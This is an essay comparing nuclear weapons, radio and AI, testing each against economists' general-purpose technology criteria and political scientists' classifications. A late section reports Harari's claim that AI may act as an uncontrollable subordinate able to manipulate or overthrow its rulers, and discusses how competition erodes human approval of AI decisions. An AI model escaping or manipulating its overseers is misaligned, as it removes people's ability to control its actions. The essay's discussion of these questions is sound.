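# Nuclear weapons, radio and AI: do they belong in one category, and how can their impact be compared?

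## Three technologies and the problem of comparing them

Nuclear weapons, radio and artificial intelligence (AI) often appear together on lists of technologies that changed civilisation or may yet do so. They have little in common as machines. Radio has been part of daily life for about a century, nuclear weapons have influenced states mostly without being used, and AI is young enough that many of its effects probably lie ahead. People who try to rank the three by importance soon find that they disagree about what to measure.

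Nuclear weapons show the problem of comparison most clearly. The American statistician Nate Silver ranks inventions on a ten-level "Technological Richter Scale", on which each level represents ten times the impact of the one below. He puts nuclear weapons on level nine, beside fire, the wheel, agriculture and the printing press. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, Silver concedes that they are "something of an odd case", since people protected by a superpower may notice little effect on their daily lives. He still ranks them this high because they were the first invention that could destroy humanity.

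Economists keep a different list, of general-purpose technologies. These start crude, improve for a long time, spread to many uses and make many other inventions possible. The usual examples are the steam engine, electricity and the computer. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) points out that nuclear weapons are not on the list, even though most people would agree that they transformed warfare and international relations. Farming, the wheel and printing are on both lists.

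### The three technologies

Radio is any use of radio waves, which are electromagnetic waves like light but with much longer wavelengths. A transmitter varies the strength or frequency of a wave, and a receiver turns the variations back into a message. Heinrich Hertz produced and detected such waves in the late 1880s. Around 1900 Guglielmo Marconi's company began putting wireless telegraphs on ships, which until then had lost contact with land soon after leaving port. Broadcasting, in which one station sends the same programme to everyone with a receiver, spread in the 1920s. Radar, which locates aircraft and ships by the waves they reflect, followed in the 1930s. Satellite links, Wi-Fi and mobile phones also use radio waves.

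Nuclear weapons are explosives that draw their energy from the nuclei of atoms. Fission weapons split heavy nuclei of uranium or plutonium. Fusion weapons, also known as hydrogen bombs, use a fission explosion to force light nuclei together, and their designers can scale them up more or less at will. The United States dropped fission bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, the only time any state has used nuclear weapons in war. Wellerstein (2014), a historian of nuclear weapons, describes the first Soviet hydrogen bomb in the megaton range, which an aircraft dropped in a test in November 1955. Its designers had planned for three megatons, the energy of three million tons of TNT, but tested it at half strength, which was still about a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Wang's *The Logic of Nuclear Exchange and the Refinement of American Deterrence Strategy* opens with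 the 2005 Nobel lecture of the economist Thomas Schelling, who called the absence of nuclear war the most spectacular event of the previous half century.

AI is a set of computing techniques for making machines behave intelligently. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone describe it as an underlying method that gives rise to a cluster of technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robotic learning. In December 2026, most people encounter AI as a chatbot, which answers in ordinary language, or an agent, which carries out tasks by itself. ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). OpenAI also sells agents that watch a customer's email and calendar, browse websites and act without a prompt.

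AI use is still far from universal. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used a generative AI tool, which produces text, images or other content, in the second quarter of 2026. Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) reports rates of 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates, 28.8% across the richer countries of the "global north" and 16.2% across the "global south".

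The most striking evidence of AI's ability comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Anthropic's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each logical step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* places the proof at the end of a run of hundreds of long-standing open problems that mathematicians have solved with AI since September.

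### What "impact" can mean

The Soviet test of 1955 shows how many things the word "impact" can cover. It changed the balance of power between the Soviet Union and the United States and increased the damage that a war between them could do, but it had almost no immediate effect on Soviet factory output or on the daily life of a family in Kansas or Kazan. A cheap radio set in that family's kitchen would have done much to change how people spent their evenings, without changing the chance of catastrophe. Anyone who calls one of these inventions more important has already chosen whether to judge by output, power between states, daily life or the risk of disaster, often without saying so.

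Even after that choice is made, nobody can observe a technology's impact directly. Estimating it requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the technology, including what people would have used instead. The atomic bombs killed more than 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But American planners had spared the cities on the target list from firebombing to save them for the new weapon, and Wellerstein, on the blog Nuclear Secrecy, judges that without the bomb the cities would probably have burned anyway. On this view the bomb hardly changed the death toll of the Second World War. That judgement depends on how long Japan would have fought on, which no one can observe, and it doesn't cover the bomb's effects in the decades after the war.

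The Riemann proof raises a similar question. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a rival 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI and had shown the draft to other mathematicians months earlier. Mathematicians are still checking it, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If it holds up, AI brought the proof of this theorem forward only slightly, and a better measure of its effect on mathematics would be the hundreds of other problems, many of which had no human proof in sight.

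Breadth is the number of areas of life that a technology changes. Electricity has great breadth because it changed lighting, factories, hospitals and communication, while nuclear weapons changed mainly war and diplomacy. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone distinguish breadth from extremity, which is the size of the change, and from practical irreversibility. They call a change practically irreversible if no group, however determined, knowledgeable and rich, could undo it. Nuclear weapons meet this test because states that dismantled every warhead would still know how to build new ones. Breadth and extremity often rise together, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use only examples in which they do. Nuclear weapons, however, have little breadth and great extremity, so anyone who gives a single score for "impact" must decide how many small changes in homes and offices are worth one large change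 in how great powers deal with each other.

Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certain kind of war has a 1% chance of breaking out in any year and would kill 100 million people. Its expected harm is

0.01 × 100,000,000 = 1,000,000 deaths a year,

the same as that of a disease which reliably kills a million people every year. The disease would show up in every hospital and every table of statistics, and the war, in most years, would show up nowhere. Nor would a long quiet period prove the figure wrong. With a 1% risk each year, the chance of passing the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 without such a war is 0.99 multiplied by itself 81 times, or about 44%.

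Silver's case for nuclear weapons is an argument of this kind, and its weak point is the probability. If the risk in the example were 0.1% a year instead of 1%, the expected harm would drop to 100,000 deaths, and an observer cannot tell from peace alone which figure is closer to the truth.

Comparing what a technology has done with what it might do means comparing history with a forecast, and forecasts based on early promise can be too high or too low. The economists Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, note that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, but that there is no obvious date when it became one. Hydrogen fuel cells also had many of the characteristics of a general-purpose technology, but engineers had not made them efficient enough to spread through the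 economy. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define their categories of AI by potential because, they argue, nobody can be certain in advance whether a system will bring about the change it makes possible.

Most of the argument about AI concerns this distinction. After the Riemann proof, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that advanced AI could be catastrophic, likened the news to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of 15% enriched uranium. Uranium at that level is too dilute for a practical bomb, which needs something nearer 90%, but a producer who has reached 15% has already done most of the enrichment work. Yudkowsky's point is about what could come next. Understanding AI takes that possibility seriously but also raises another, that the skill that solved the problem may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, and the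 same models might struggle to plan a wedding. People can agree on what AI did in November 2026 and still disagree widely about its potential.

### Choosing the unit

Each of the three technologies can be defined narrowly or broadly, and the choice affects the comparison. "Nuclear weapons" refers to one application of nuclear physics, while "nuclear fission" also includes power stations, submarine engines and the reactors that make isotopes for hospitals. The agricultural economist Ruttan (2008), in *General Purpose Technology, Revolutionary Technology, and Technological Maturity*, lists nuclear power among the important general-purpose technologies of the twentieth century, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone report that economists do not generally count it as one. The broader definition therefore strengthens the case for treating nuclear technology as general-purpose but does not settle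 it.

Radio has the same problem, because the word can mean broadcasting, with its news, music and political speeches, or every use of radio waves, which adds radar, mobile phones and the satellites that Ruttan lists under space communication. If AI means only chatbots, it leaves out the systems that recognise faces, recommend videos or steer drones. Bekar and colleagues hold that, strictly speaking, a technology is the knowledge of how to make and use a thing, not the thing itself. By that definition, the bomb and the power station share a large part of one technology, which makes it hard to separate nuclear weapons from nuclear power.

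Nuclear weapons are a single application, so comparing them with the whole of AI gives AI an advantage in breadth that has nothing to do with how either one works. It is fairer to compare nuclear weapons with broadcasting and chatbots, or nuclear fission with radio waves and AI. A military planner might reasonably compare nuclear weapons with autonomous weapons, such as swarms of drones, rather than with chatbots, since Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that autonomous weapons could change conflict as irreversibly as nuclear weapons did.

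### Why the order matters

How a technology is classified matters partly because calling it general-purpose makes a case for subsidising it. Ruttan, drawing on earlier economic models, argues that the companies that develop a general-purpose technology capture only part of the gains, because much of the benefit goes to firms that build applications on it. Private investors therefore put in too little, too late. Most of the major general-purpose technologies of the twentieth century needed several decades of public support, often through military research and purchasing, before they could survive without it. The case for subsidy applies less well to AI in 2026, when, as Mediasat reports, OpenAI brings in $10 billion a quarter and Anthropic earned $17 billion in its latest quarter.

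The choice of comparison also affects how AI should be regulated. Governments keep nuclear material under licence, guard and inspection. They assign frequencies to broadcasters and attach conditions to the licences. For electricity, they mostly set safety standards and let people plug in what they like. If AI resembles enriched uranium, as Yudkowsky's remark implies, a private company should not hold the most powerful models without strict state control, but if it resembles electricity, the same controls would obstruct thousands of harmless uses.

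The ranking also affects how early people start to prepare. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, has called AI "more profound than fire or electricity". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, who quote the remark, want policymakers to be explicit about what such a claim would involve. They suggest that AI might cause change on the scale of the industrial revolution without going through milder stages first. If so, governments that waited for a smaller shock as a warning would not get one.

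## Whether one definition covers nuclear weapons, radio and AI

The most detailed definitions of a society-changing technology come from economists, and most of them go back to *General Purpose Technologies: 'Engines of Growth'?*, a 1995 paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. Their definition has three parts, as Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) explain in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*. A general-purpose technology has general applicability, which means that many industries use it as an input. It has technological dynamism, so its performance keeps rising or its cost keeps falling. It also has innovational complementarities, which means that the industries using it gain more from their own inventions, and those inventions make the technology worth improving further.

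Innovational complementarities mean that a technology's makers and its users each gain more from innovating when the other does. When a chip maker brings out a faster processor, software firms can write more demanding programs, which give the chip maker a reason to build a faster processor still. But if chip makers expect little new software and software firms expect no better chips, both invest too little, and even a promising technology stalls.

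Nuclear weapons do not meet this definition because they are not generally applicable. They improved very quickly, and by 1954 the United States had tested a device about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but only armed forces use them. American and Soviet engineers tried using nuclear explosions to dig and to free natural gas, but neither country developed a lasting industry from this. Radio and AI fit better, but with only three broad criteria, a determined advocate could make a great many technologies fit. Vannuccini and Prytkova list carbon nanotubes, 3D printing and a technique for recombining DNA among the technologies researchers have called general-purpose.

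### The six characteristics

Bekar and colleagues use a longer list. In their account a general-purpose technology has all six of these characteristics:

1. Two-way links with supporting technologies. The technology improves together with the things that make and run it. Engineers use computers to design chips, and better chips make better computers.
2. Links with the technologies it enables. Inventors can build things on it that were impossible or too expensive before, as they built the computer on electricity.
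3. Links with socially transforming technologies. Some of the later inventions change how people organise the economy, politics or social life. Electric motors helped to make Ford's assembly line possible, the assembly line turned out the family car in large numbers, and the car helped to create the suburb.
4. No close substitutes. For most of its uses nothing else would do, and the systems around it would stop working without it.
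5. Wide application. It has many uses, like electricity, or one general use that most of the economy needs, like the railway.
6. Crude beginnings. It starts out rough, often with few uses, and acquires the other five characteristics over time.

Bekar and colleagues deliberately left productivity growth off their list of six characteristics so that they could ask when a general-purpose technology raises productivity and when it doesn't. Lasers, for example, have all six and are used in observatories, shops and hospitals, but they fitted into the existing economy and caused no visible upheaval in the national statistics. A lack of a surge in output is therefore not enough to exclude radio or AI.

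Bekar and colleagues work through the list for electricity and for the three-masted sailing ship. The same method gives these results for nuclear weapons, radio and AI, with nuclear fission alongside for comparison:

| Characteristic | Nuclear weapons | Radio (all uses of radio waves) | AI | Nuclear fission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way links with supporting technologies | Yes: uranium enrichment, missiles, computers | Yes: valves, transistors, aerials | Yes: chips, data centres, training data | Yes: enrichment, reactors, fuel handling |
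| Links with the technologies it enables | Few outside the arsenal | Yes: radar, satellite navigation, mobile phones | Yes: machine translation, agents | Some: nuclear submarines, medical isotopes |
| Links with socially transforming technologies | Doubtful: changed politics, hardly the economy | Yes: broadcasting, mobile phones | Probably, but early | Doubtful |
| No close substitutes | Yes, since the hydrogen bomb | Yes for anything that moves, no for listening at home | Doubtful: people can do much of the work | No for electricity, yes for submarines |
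| Wide application | No | Yes | Yes | Doubtful: mostly by way of electricity |
| Crude beginnings | Yes in power, no in range of uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The doubtful cells for nuclear weapons and AI

Weapons laboratories were eager early customers for electronic computers. Engineers could have built these computers without nuclear weapons, perhaps more slowly, but not without electricity. The strongest case for the bomb leading to another technology is the intercontinental missile, which armed forces paid for to carry warheads. It would have been an absurdly expensive way to deliver ordinary explosives, and it led to satellite launchers. Even so, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone judge that nuclear weapons did not lead, at least not directly, to more broadly transformative technologies.

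Bekar and colleagues distinguish the technologies that an invention enables from those that transform society, because many ordinary technologies are linked to plenty of the first kind and none of the second. Nuclear weapons are nearly the reverse, since they reorganised alliances, military planning and diplomacy with hardly any civilian inventions in between. Whether they qualify depends on how strictly one reads a condition that Bekar and colleagues wrote with economies in mind.

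Nuclear weapons clearly lack wide application, and such a firm negative finding is unusual. Bekar and colleagues argue that finding all six characteristics proves a technology is general-purpose, but that failing to find them normally proves little, since later research may turn up more. They borrow an example from the philosopher Karl Popper. Failing to find an angel can't refute the claim that angels exist, though it can refute the claim that a visible angel is in this room. The claim that nuclear weapons have wide application is like the claim about the room, because their uses are few enough to list completely, and governments have had eight decades to add to them.

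AI is harder to classify. In 2021, Vannuccini and Prytkova tested it against Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's criteria for a general-purpose technology and judged the label premature. They accepted that AI was improving and prompting other inventions, but the learning systems of the time were tied to particular tasks, so a program that recognised images could not also translate. That part of their case no longer holds, because a single model in 2026 can translate, write programs and prove theorems.

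Their other argument has held up better. They point out that AI combines algorithms, computing power, data and the problem environment in which a system works, and that each of these has its own industry and rules. They would rather call it a "large technical system", a concept scholars have also applied to telecommunications, because AI resembles an infrastructure more than a single device. This is a better objection to the word "technology" than to the six characteristics. Bekar and colleagues allow a general-purpose technology to be a group of closely related technologies, and electricity also depends on generators, transformers and transmission lines that different firms make.

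The hardest requirement for AI to meet is that a technology have no close substitutes, because people can do much of what AI does. But no workforce is large enough to read millions of scans or answer a billion people every week. Bekar and colleagues suggest imagining that the technology is gone and everyone has to use the next best alternative. They say that without electricity, semaphore and fast mail could replace the telephone, but nothing could replace the internet. By the same test, most offices without AI would go back to the way they worked in 2021.

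Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, would drop the condition about substitutes. They argue that almost any general-purpose technology has substitutes, even if the substitutes are worse at some things. In the 1930s, for example, the British gas and electricity industries competed hard for household customers, yet nobody denies that electricity is general-purpose. Cave, Waterson and Battisti keep the conditions of scope for improvement, variety of uses, and links with other technologies and inventions. They also require that the technology make other inputs, including human skill, more productive.

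That requirement removes AI's old problem but creates a new one. If AI mostly helps people do more, it passes easily. If it mostly replaces workers, the largest input in the economy, someone would have to show that the remaining workers, machines and materials become more productive as a result. Nuclear weapons still don't qualify because they have too few uses.

### Radio as a technology in its own right

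Bekar and colleagues list radio among the many products that electricity made possible, along with television, electronic computers and the internet, but don't give it an entry of its own. Other lists omit it too. Ruttan (2006) lists six general-purpose technologies: aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and the space industries. Several of these would be of little use without radio links. On this view, radio is a branch of electricity or electronics, and estimating its impact separately makes no more sense than doing so for the electric motor.

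Dependence on electricity cannot be the reason, however, because lasers and computers need electricity too, and Bekar and colleagues count both as general-purpose in their own right. They expect several such technologies to exist at any one time and to build on one another. A better question is whether radio can do things that electricity cannot do without it. Wires carried telegrams and telephone calls for decades before Marconi, but they could not reach a ship crossing the Atlantic or an aircraft in flight, and radar and satellite navigation have no wired version. Radio in the broad sense has therefore enabled many technologies of its own.

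The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006), reviewing the 2005 book in which Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar set out their theory, thinks it confuses inputs that have many uses with outputs that have many uses. Their list includes ships and printing presses but not the screw, which goes into almost every machine. Electric power and microprocessors go directly into making other goods, whereas a printing press makes only printed matter, which then serves many purposes. Broadcasting is like the printing press, since a transmitter delivers only programmes, which may be concerts, weather forecasts or a dictator's speeches.

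Bekar and colleagues address the difficulty by offering two versions of their definition. The narrow version requires many uses. The broad one, which they prefer, requires only wide use across most of the economy, so it includes printing, railways and the sailing ship. Radio waves satisfy the narrow version because they carry speech and data, locate aircraft, guide ships and heat food. Broadcasting considered on its own could meet only the broad version, and it seems to fit even that poorly, because its main customers were households, not industries, and cable can deliver the same programmes.

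The two meanings of radio also differ in how long their economic effects should last. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare inventions such as the light bulb with general-purpose technologies. The light bulb raises productivity growth while people are buying their first ones. Once the market is full, output per hour stays higher but no longer grows faster. A general-purpose technology has a longer-lived effect because it keeps leading to new inventions. By this comparison, the radio set resembles the light bulb, while radio waves, which later led to radar, mobile phones and Wi-Fi, are closer to a general-purpose technology such as the dynamo. Baily and colleagues think the future effect of generative AI on productivity is still uncertain, and that AI may matter most as a method of invention, as the microscope did.

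Patent citations proved a poor way to judge whether electricity is a general-purpose technology. Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas (2004) measured how widely later patents cited electrical ones, found that chemical patents had a broader influence, and concluded that electricity did not meet the usual definitions. Bekar and colleagues reply that inventors who rely wholly on electricity rarely cite a patent for it, and that the data left out computers and communications, two of electricity's largest applications. Citations would understate radio's influence in the same way, because someone patenting a taxi app has no reason to cite the transmitter the app depends on.

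Dividing radio into separate technologies does not help either. Cave and colleagues consider whether 5G (fifth-generation mobile networks) could be a general-purpose technology on its own, and advise asking which critical constraint on the economy it relaxes and whether anything else could relax it. They note that companies have marketed 5G as a transformation rather than just a better 4G. If 5G counted separately, radar, Wi-Fi and broadcasting would have to as well, and most of them would have a weaker claim than radio as a whole. Radio as a single category belongs on the list of general-purpose technologies, though less securely than electricity or the computer.

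### The bomb and nuclear fission

The same choice of unit matters more for nuclear technology. In the table, nuclear weapons alone fail three criteria, clearly or partly: enabled technologies, wide application and growth in their range of uses. Assessing fission as a whole, including its civilian uses, makes some of the clear failures doubtful.

Nuclear fission resembles a general-purpose technology more than the bomb does, but it still falls short on at least one characteristic, the absence of close substitutes. Most people who benefit from a nuclear power station do so through the electricity grid, and a factory runs the same way on current from coal, gas or a dam. The wide application belongs to electricity, and fission has several close substitutes as a way of generating it. The submarine is a better example of a use without a close substitute, because a diesel boat cannot stay submerged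 for months, but it is another military use.

Ruttan gets a different result, partly because of how he draws his categories. In one paper he lists "nuclear energy and electric power" as a single item among five general-purpose technologies, which credits nuclear reactors with everything that uses electricity. He wanted to show how much commercial technology came out of military research and purchasing, so he had reason to choose cases with a military origin. *Review article: Is war necessary for economic growth?*, which assesses his 2006 book on six general-purpose technologies, found the research too casual to support the book's conclusions.

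There is also a limit to how far the unit can be widened. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar distinguish general-purpose technologies from general-purpose principles, which people use to develop a whole range of technologies. Mechanical advantage is a principle, and knowing how to make a lever is a technology. The fact that splitting a uranium nucleus with a neutron releases more neutrons looks much more like a principle than a technology. On this reading, the bomb and the reactor are two technologies that share one principle, and the reactor's uses don't count as uses of the bomb. This is less of a problem for radio, because broadcasting, radar and mobile phones share transmitters, receivers and aerials as well as the physics.

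### Field's objection

Some economic historians doubt that "general-purpose technology" is a useful category. Alexander Field, writing in 2011, pointed to the cotton gin, which only separates cotton fibre from seeds but arguably had large effects on total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined). The felt-tip pen has many uses, but it was a small improvement on earlier pens, so its social saving, the extra cost of doing the same work with the next best alternative, is close to nothing. Given such examples, Field saw little reason to treat generality as the mark of a great technology. He also doubted that steam, electricity and computing had enough in common to justify a shared category.

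Bekar and colleagues accept the point about the cotton gin. They say their theory allows other inventions to have equally large effects. They exclude the felt-tip pen because it has many close substitutes. They answer the doubt about steam, electricity and computing by arguing that every theory groups unlike things. Economists find it useful to group firms as monopolies or oligopolies, although the firms in each group differ in most respects. General-purpose technologies lie at one end of a continuous range, so there will always be borderline cases, but the category is useful because it helps economists model growth.

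The answer about the pen relies on the condition that Cave and colleagues reject. Without that condition, the pen can probably still be ruled out because it has little scope for improvement and has inspired few other inventions. The concession about the cotton gin matters more here, because it means that a general-purpose technology need not be more important than a single-purpose one. Nuclear weapons can fail the economists' definition and still matter more than lasers, which meet it. Almost anyone who has thought about war would say that ranking the two by generality puts them in the wrong order.

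### Three levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone try to make room for technologies of the cotton-gin kind. They wrote their definitions for AI, but each has a historical parallel, so it is possible to apply them to other inventions. All their levels require practically irreversible change, and they differ in breadth and extremity:

- Narrowly transformative AI could cause such change mainly in one domain, such as warfare or education. The parallel is the effect of nuclear weapons on warfare.
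- Transformative AI could change most of the important aspects of life and society. The parallels are electricity and the internal combustion engine, and one sign would be a rise in productivity across the economy.
- Radically transformative AI would do the same and would also bring about radical changes in the measures of human progress and well-being, or reverse trends that people had thought permanent. The parallels are the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

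Their scheme does not classify radio, but their definitions can be applied to it. No government could now shut down radio transmission without grounding aircraft, cutting off ships and disabling every mobile phone, so the change is practically irreversible. The breadth of its impact is harder to judge. Radio reshaped long-distance communication, navigation, air warfare, home entertainment and political campaigning, but it affected farming, manufacturing and medicine later and less, mostly through mobile data. That puts radio at the lower edge of "transformative", some way below electricity.

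Broadcasting on its own is at most narrowly transformative, and even that is questionable. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone count a change as irreversible only if it creates, destroys or impairs something that has no functional equivalent, and television and internet streaming now do most of what a radio station does. Many countries could close their transmitters without much loss, but the habit that broadcasting created, of millions of people hearing the same voice at the same moment, would continue on other equipment.

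Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence or consensus that a single technology has ever caused radically transformative change. They attribute the great revolutions to clusters of technologies combined with other changes in society. Steam power is the obvious candidate, but its role is disputed. According to Mokyr, the 2005 book by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar treats steam as a relatively minor factor in the Industrial Revolution, even though the three economists are among the strongest believers in general-purpose technologies.

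Whether AI is treated as one technology or a cluster of them affects any claim that it will outdo everything before it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that AI might reach the highest level partly because it is a cluster, but then it should be compared with other clusters. Radio belongs to a cluster with valves, transistors, computers and telecommunications, which would also come out well above radio alone. AI as a whole may look larger than radio because a whole cluster is being compared with one member of another.

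Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also judge nuclear weapons and AI by different standards. They define the levels of AI by what a system has the potential to do, but they rank nuclear weapons by what those weapons have done so far, which is to change relations between great powers. If both were judged by potential, nuclear weapons would move up. A full exchange between the United States and Russia would affect every important aspect of life and could reverse two centuries of growth in population and output, which fits the definition of the radically transformative level. Nuclear weapons are at the bottom of the scale only because no such war has happened.

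### How scholars of international relations classify them

Political scientists usually sort technologies by how they affect power between states. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, begins by sorting them by purpose. Communication technologies, such as the telegraph, connect people in different places. Munitions, such as missiles and bullets, damage a target. Transport technologies include the railway and the bicycle. Enabling technologies, such as electricity, have no single purpose and become part of many other inventions. Horowitz puts AI in this last group and calls it "the ultimate enabler".

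His main evidence is that the same software serves civilian and military ends. Unlike a bullet, an image-recognition program has everyday civilian uses, such as labelling holiday photographs. In Project Maven, an American military programme, similar algorithms sort through drone video. AI can also steer drone swarms and help commanders forecast and plan.

In Horowitz's account, military AI that stays close to commercial AI should spread quickly between countries, giving the first to use it only a brief advantage. The lead will last longer if the most valuable military systems instead come out of secret defence research, or need more computing power than most states can afford. In either case, much depends on how armed forces organise themselves to use the technology. Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first saw it as a source of spotter planes for its battleships.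 The Japanese and American navies used it as a mobile airfield and changed naval warfare.

Under Horowitz's scheme, nuclear weapons are munitions, radio began as a communication technology and AI is an enabler, so the three belong to different categories. Radio does not fit its category well because it is also an enabler. Radar finds targets without connecting people, and radio links steer the drones in Horowitz's own examples. He focused on narrow AI, meaning systems for one constrained task, because experts in 2018 disagreed widely about anything more general. The more general systems of 2026 strengthen the comparison between AI and electricity.

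AI is relevant to weapons because an enabling technology can change what existing munitions do. Part of AI's effect on the world may therefore come through the nuclear weapons it is being compared with. According to Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), Horowitz has written on AI and strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear-armed state sees an advantage in striking first.

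Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, classifies innovations by the nature of the technology and by how far the public sector drives it, and argues that both influence its effects on world politics. His two main examples are nuclear weapons and the internet. He also stresses that world politics in turn changes the pace of invention. The clearest example is the atomic bomb, which the American government built at enormous cost because it was at war.

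Radio and AI fall on the private side of Drezner's division, though neither fits it neatly. Marconi's company developed wireless telegraphy as a business, but navies were among its important customers and governments soon took control of the frequencies. Horowitz observed in 2018 that companies and universities were driving progress in AI, and DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, refused to work with armed forces. By this standard AI is closer to early radio than to the bomb, because a government that wants to control AI has to deal with the firms that already own it, whereas control of the bomb began inside the state.

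*Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?*, a study published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, combines the economic and military views by calling AI a "strategic general purpose technology". It predicts a distinctive pattern of politics among states, firms and researchers for technologies that promise great economic value and also affect national security. Radio would qualify because it was used both to broadcast entertainment and to guide bombers. Nuclear weapons would not, because they lack the economic value. The uncertainty extends beyond AI. Drezner (2025), in *An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions*, attributes some of the disagreement over whether China will overtake the United States to uncertainty about which economic sector will be decisive.

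### A definition wide enough for all three

A definition that includes nuclear weapons cannot require wide application, which rules out the idea of a general-purpose technology. The best remaining candidate is practically irreversible change in at least one important domain of life, the minimum that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone require at every level. Nuclear weapons meet it through warfare and diplomacy, and radio waves through communication and transport. AI meets it if developers cannot recall the models that people have already downloaded, and if schools and software firms will not return to their old methods. This is likely, but after so few years it is partly a forecast.

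Mokyr's category of macroinventions, or radical new inventions, is another possibility. Bekar and colleagues think it is too broad for economic theory because it also includes spectacles, the hot-air balloon and the bicycle. Practical irreversibility is also too broad. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the QWERTY keyboard as an example of a choice that has become very hard to undo, since people still use it although many consider it a poor layout. Only the word "important" excludes it from the class, and people will disagree about what is important.

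The looser definition is also much less useful than the economists' version. If a technology is general-purpose, it will probably spread across industries and lead to further inventions, and early public support for it will probably be worthwhile. None of this follows from a technology having irreversibly changed one domain. Nuclear weapons, radio and AI can all fit the looser definition, but we can't infer from this how many people a technology affects or how much harm it could do.

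## Whether AI is a tool in the same sense as the other two

Economists and political scientists who classify AI mostly assume that it is a tool people use, like a radio or a bomb. The historian Yuval Noah Harari disputes this because he thinks AI can act by itself. If he is right, AI does not belong in a category with nuclear weapons and radio. Some economists think AI is unusual for a different reason, because it can help to invent things. These two claims often appear together, but a machine can have either ability without the other. A landmine can explode with nobody operating it but does not help people invent things, and microscopes have led to thousands of discoveries but do not act by themselves.

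### The claim that AI decides

In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his book *Nexus*, Harari distinguishes AI from the printing press and the atom bomb by who makes the decisions. People decide what to print and which cities to bomb, but with AI, he argues, the machine begins to make those decisions and eventually decides which new AIs to develop. His everyday examples are banks that let AI decide on loans and universities that let it choose students. At Davos in January 2026, he compared AI to a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder.

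He also warns dictators that putting AI at the centre of government brings in a subordinate they may not be able to control, more like a courtier than a weapon. Roman emperors never fell to democratic revolutions, but generals, governors and relatives overthrew or manipulated dozens of them.

Some older machines also acted without a person choosing the moment. In the Second World War, Allied anti-aircraft shells carried a small radio transmitter and exploded when the echo from an aircraft grew strong enough. But the shell responded to one signal in one way, while an AI agent with a general goal can choose among a vast number of steps, many of which its makers never considered. The agents of 2026 fit Harari's description better than the chatbots of 2024, which he called extremely primitive.

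Still, an AI agent usually has only the authority that somebody has given it. A bank that lets a program approve loans can take that power back. When Harari speaks of AI choosing which cities to bomb, he is describing a power that governments could give it. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that no AI will start a nuclear war soon, but argues that AI makes people more likely to start one.

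Competition may make it hard to keep such promises. A bank or an air force that checks every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI as an independent agent, but they accept this point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). If a person must approve every action, they write, either the approval becomes a formality or a less safe competitor wins. So the disagreement is about whether people can control a system without approving each step.

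### AI as a method of invention

The phrase "the invention of a method of invention" goes back to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead in 1925. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches applied the idea to hybrid corn. Breeders inbred separate lines of corn for several generations and then crossed them to get seed with much higher yields. No single hybrid suited every climate, so they repeated the procedure for one region after another. This method of producing new varieties was worth far more than any one variety.

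Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern asked in 2019 whether machine learning, in which programs learn from examples, could be a method of this kind. Much research is laborious searching, and each additional attempt is expensive. A program that predicts which few of ten thousand compounds are worth testing saves most of that work and can do the same for the next disease.

Baily and colleagues use the idea to explain why some inventions raise the level of productivity while others raise its growth rate. Suppose, with hypothetical figures, that output per hour normally grows by 1.5% a year. A light bulb that adds 5% to output, spread over ten years, raises growth to about 2% for that decade, and then growth returns to 1.5%. A new method of invention might raise growth only to 1.8%, but permanently. After ten years it has added 3%, compared with the light bulb's 5%. It overtakes the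 light bulb in the seventeenth year, and after fifty years it has added 16%.

The growth rate stays higher because the same research budget now produces more inventions each year, each with its own small light-bulb effect. This assumes that new ideas do not become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Firms also have to invest in using the results.

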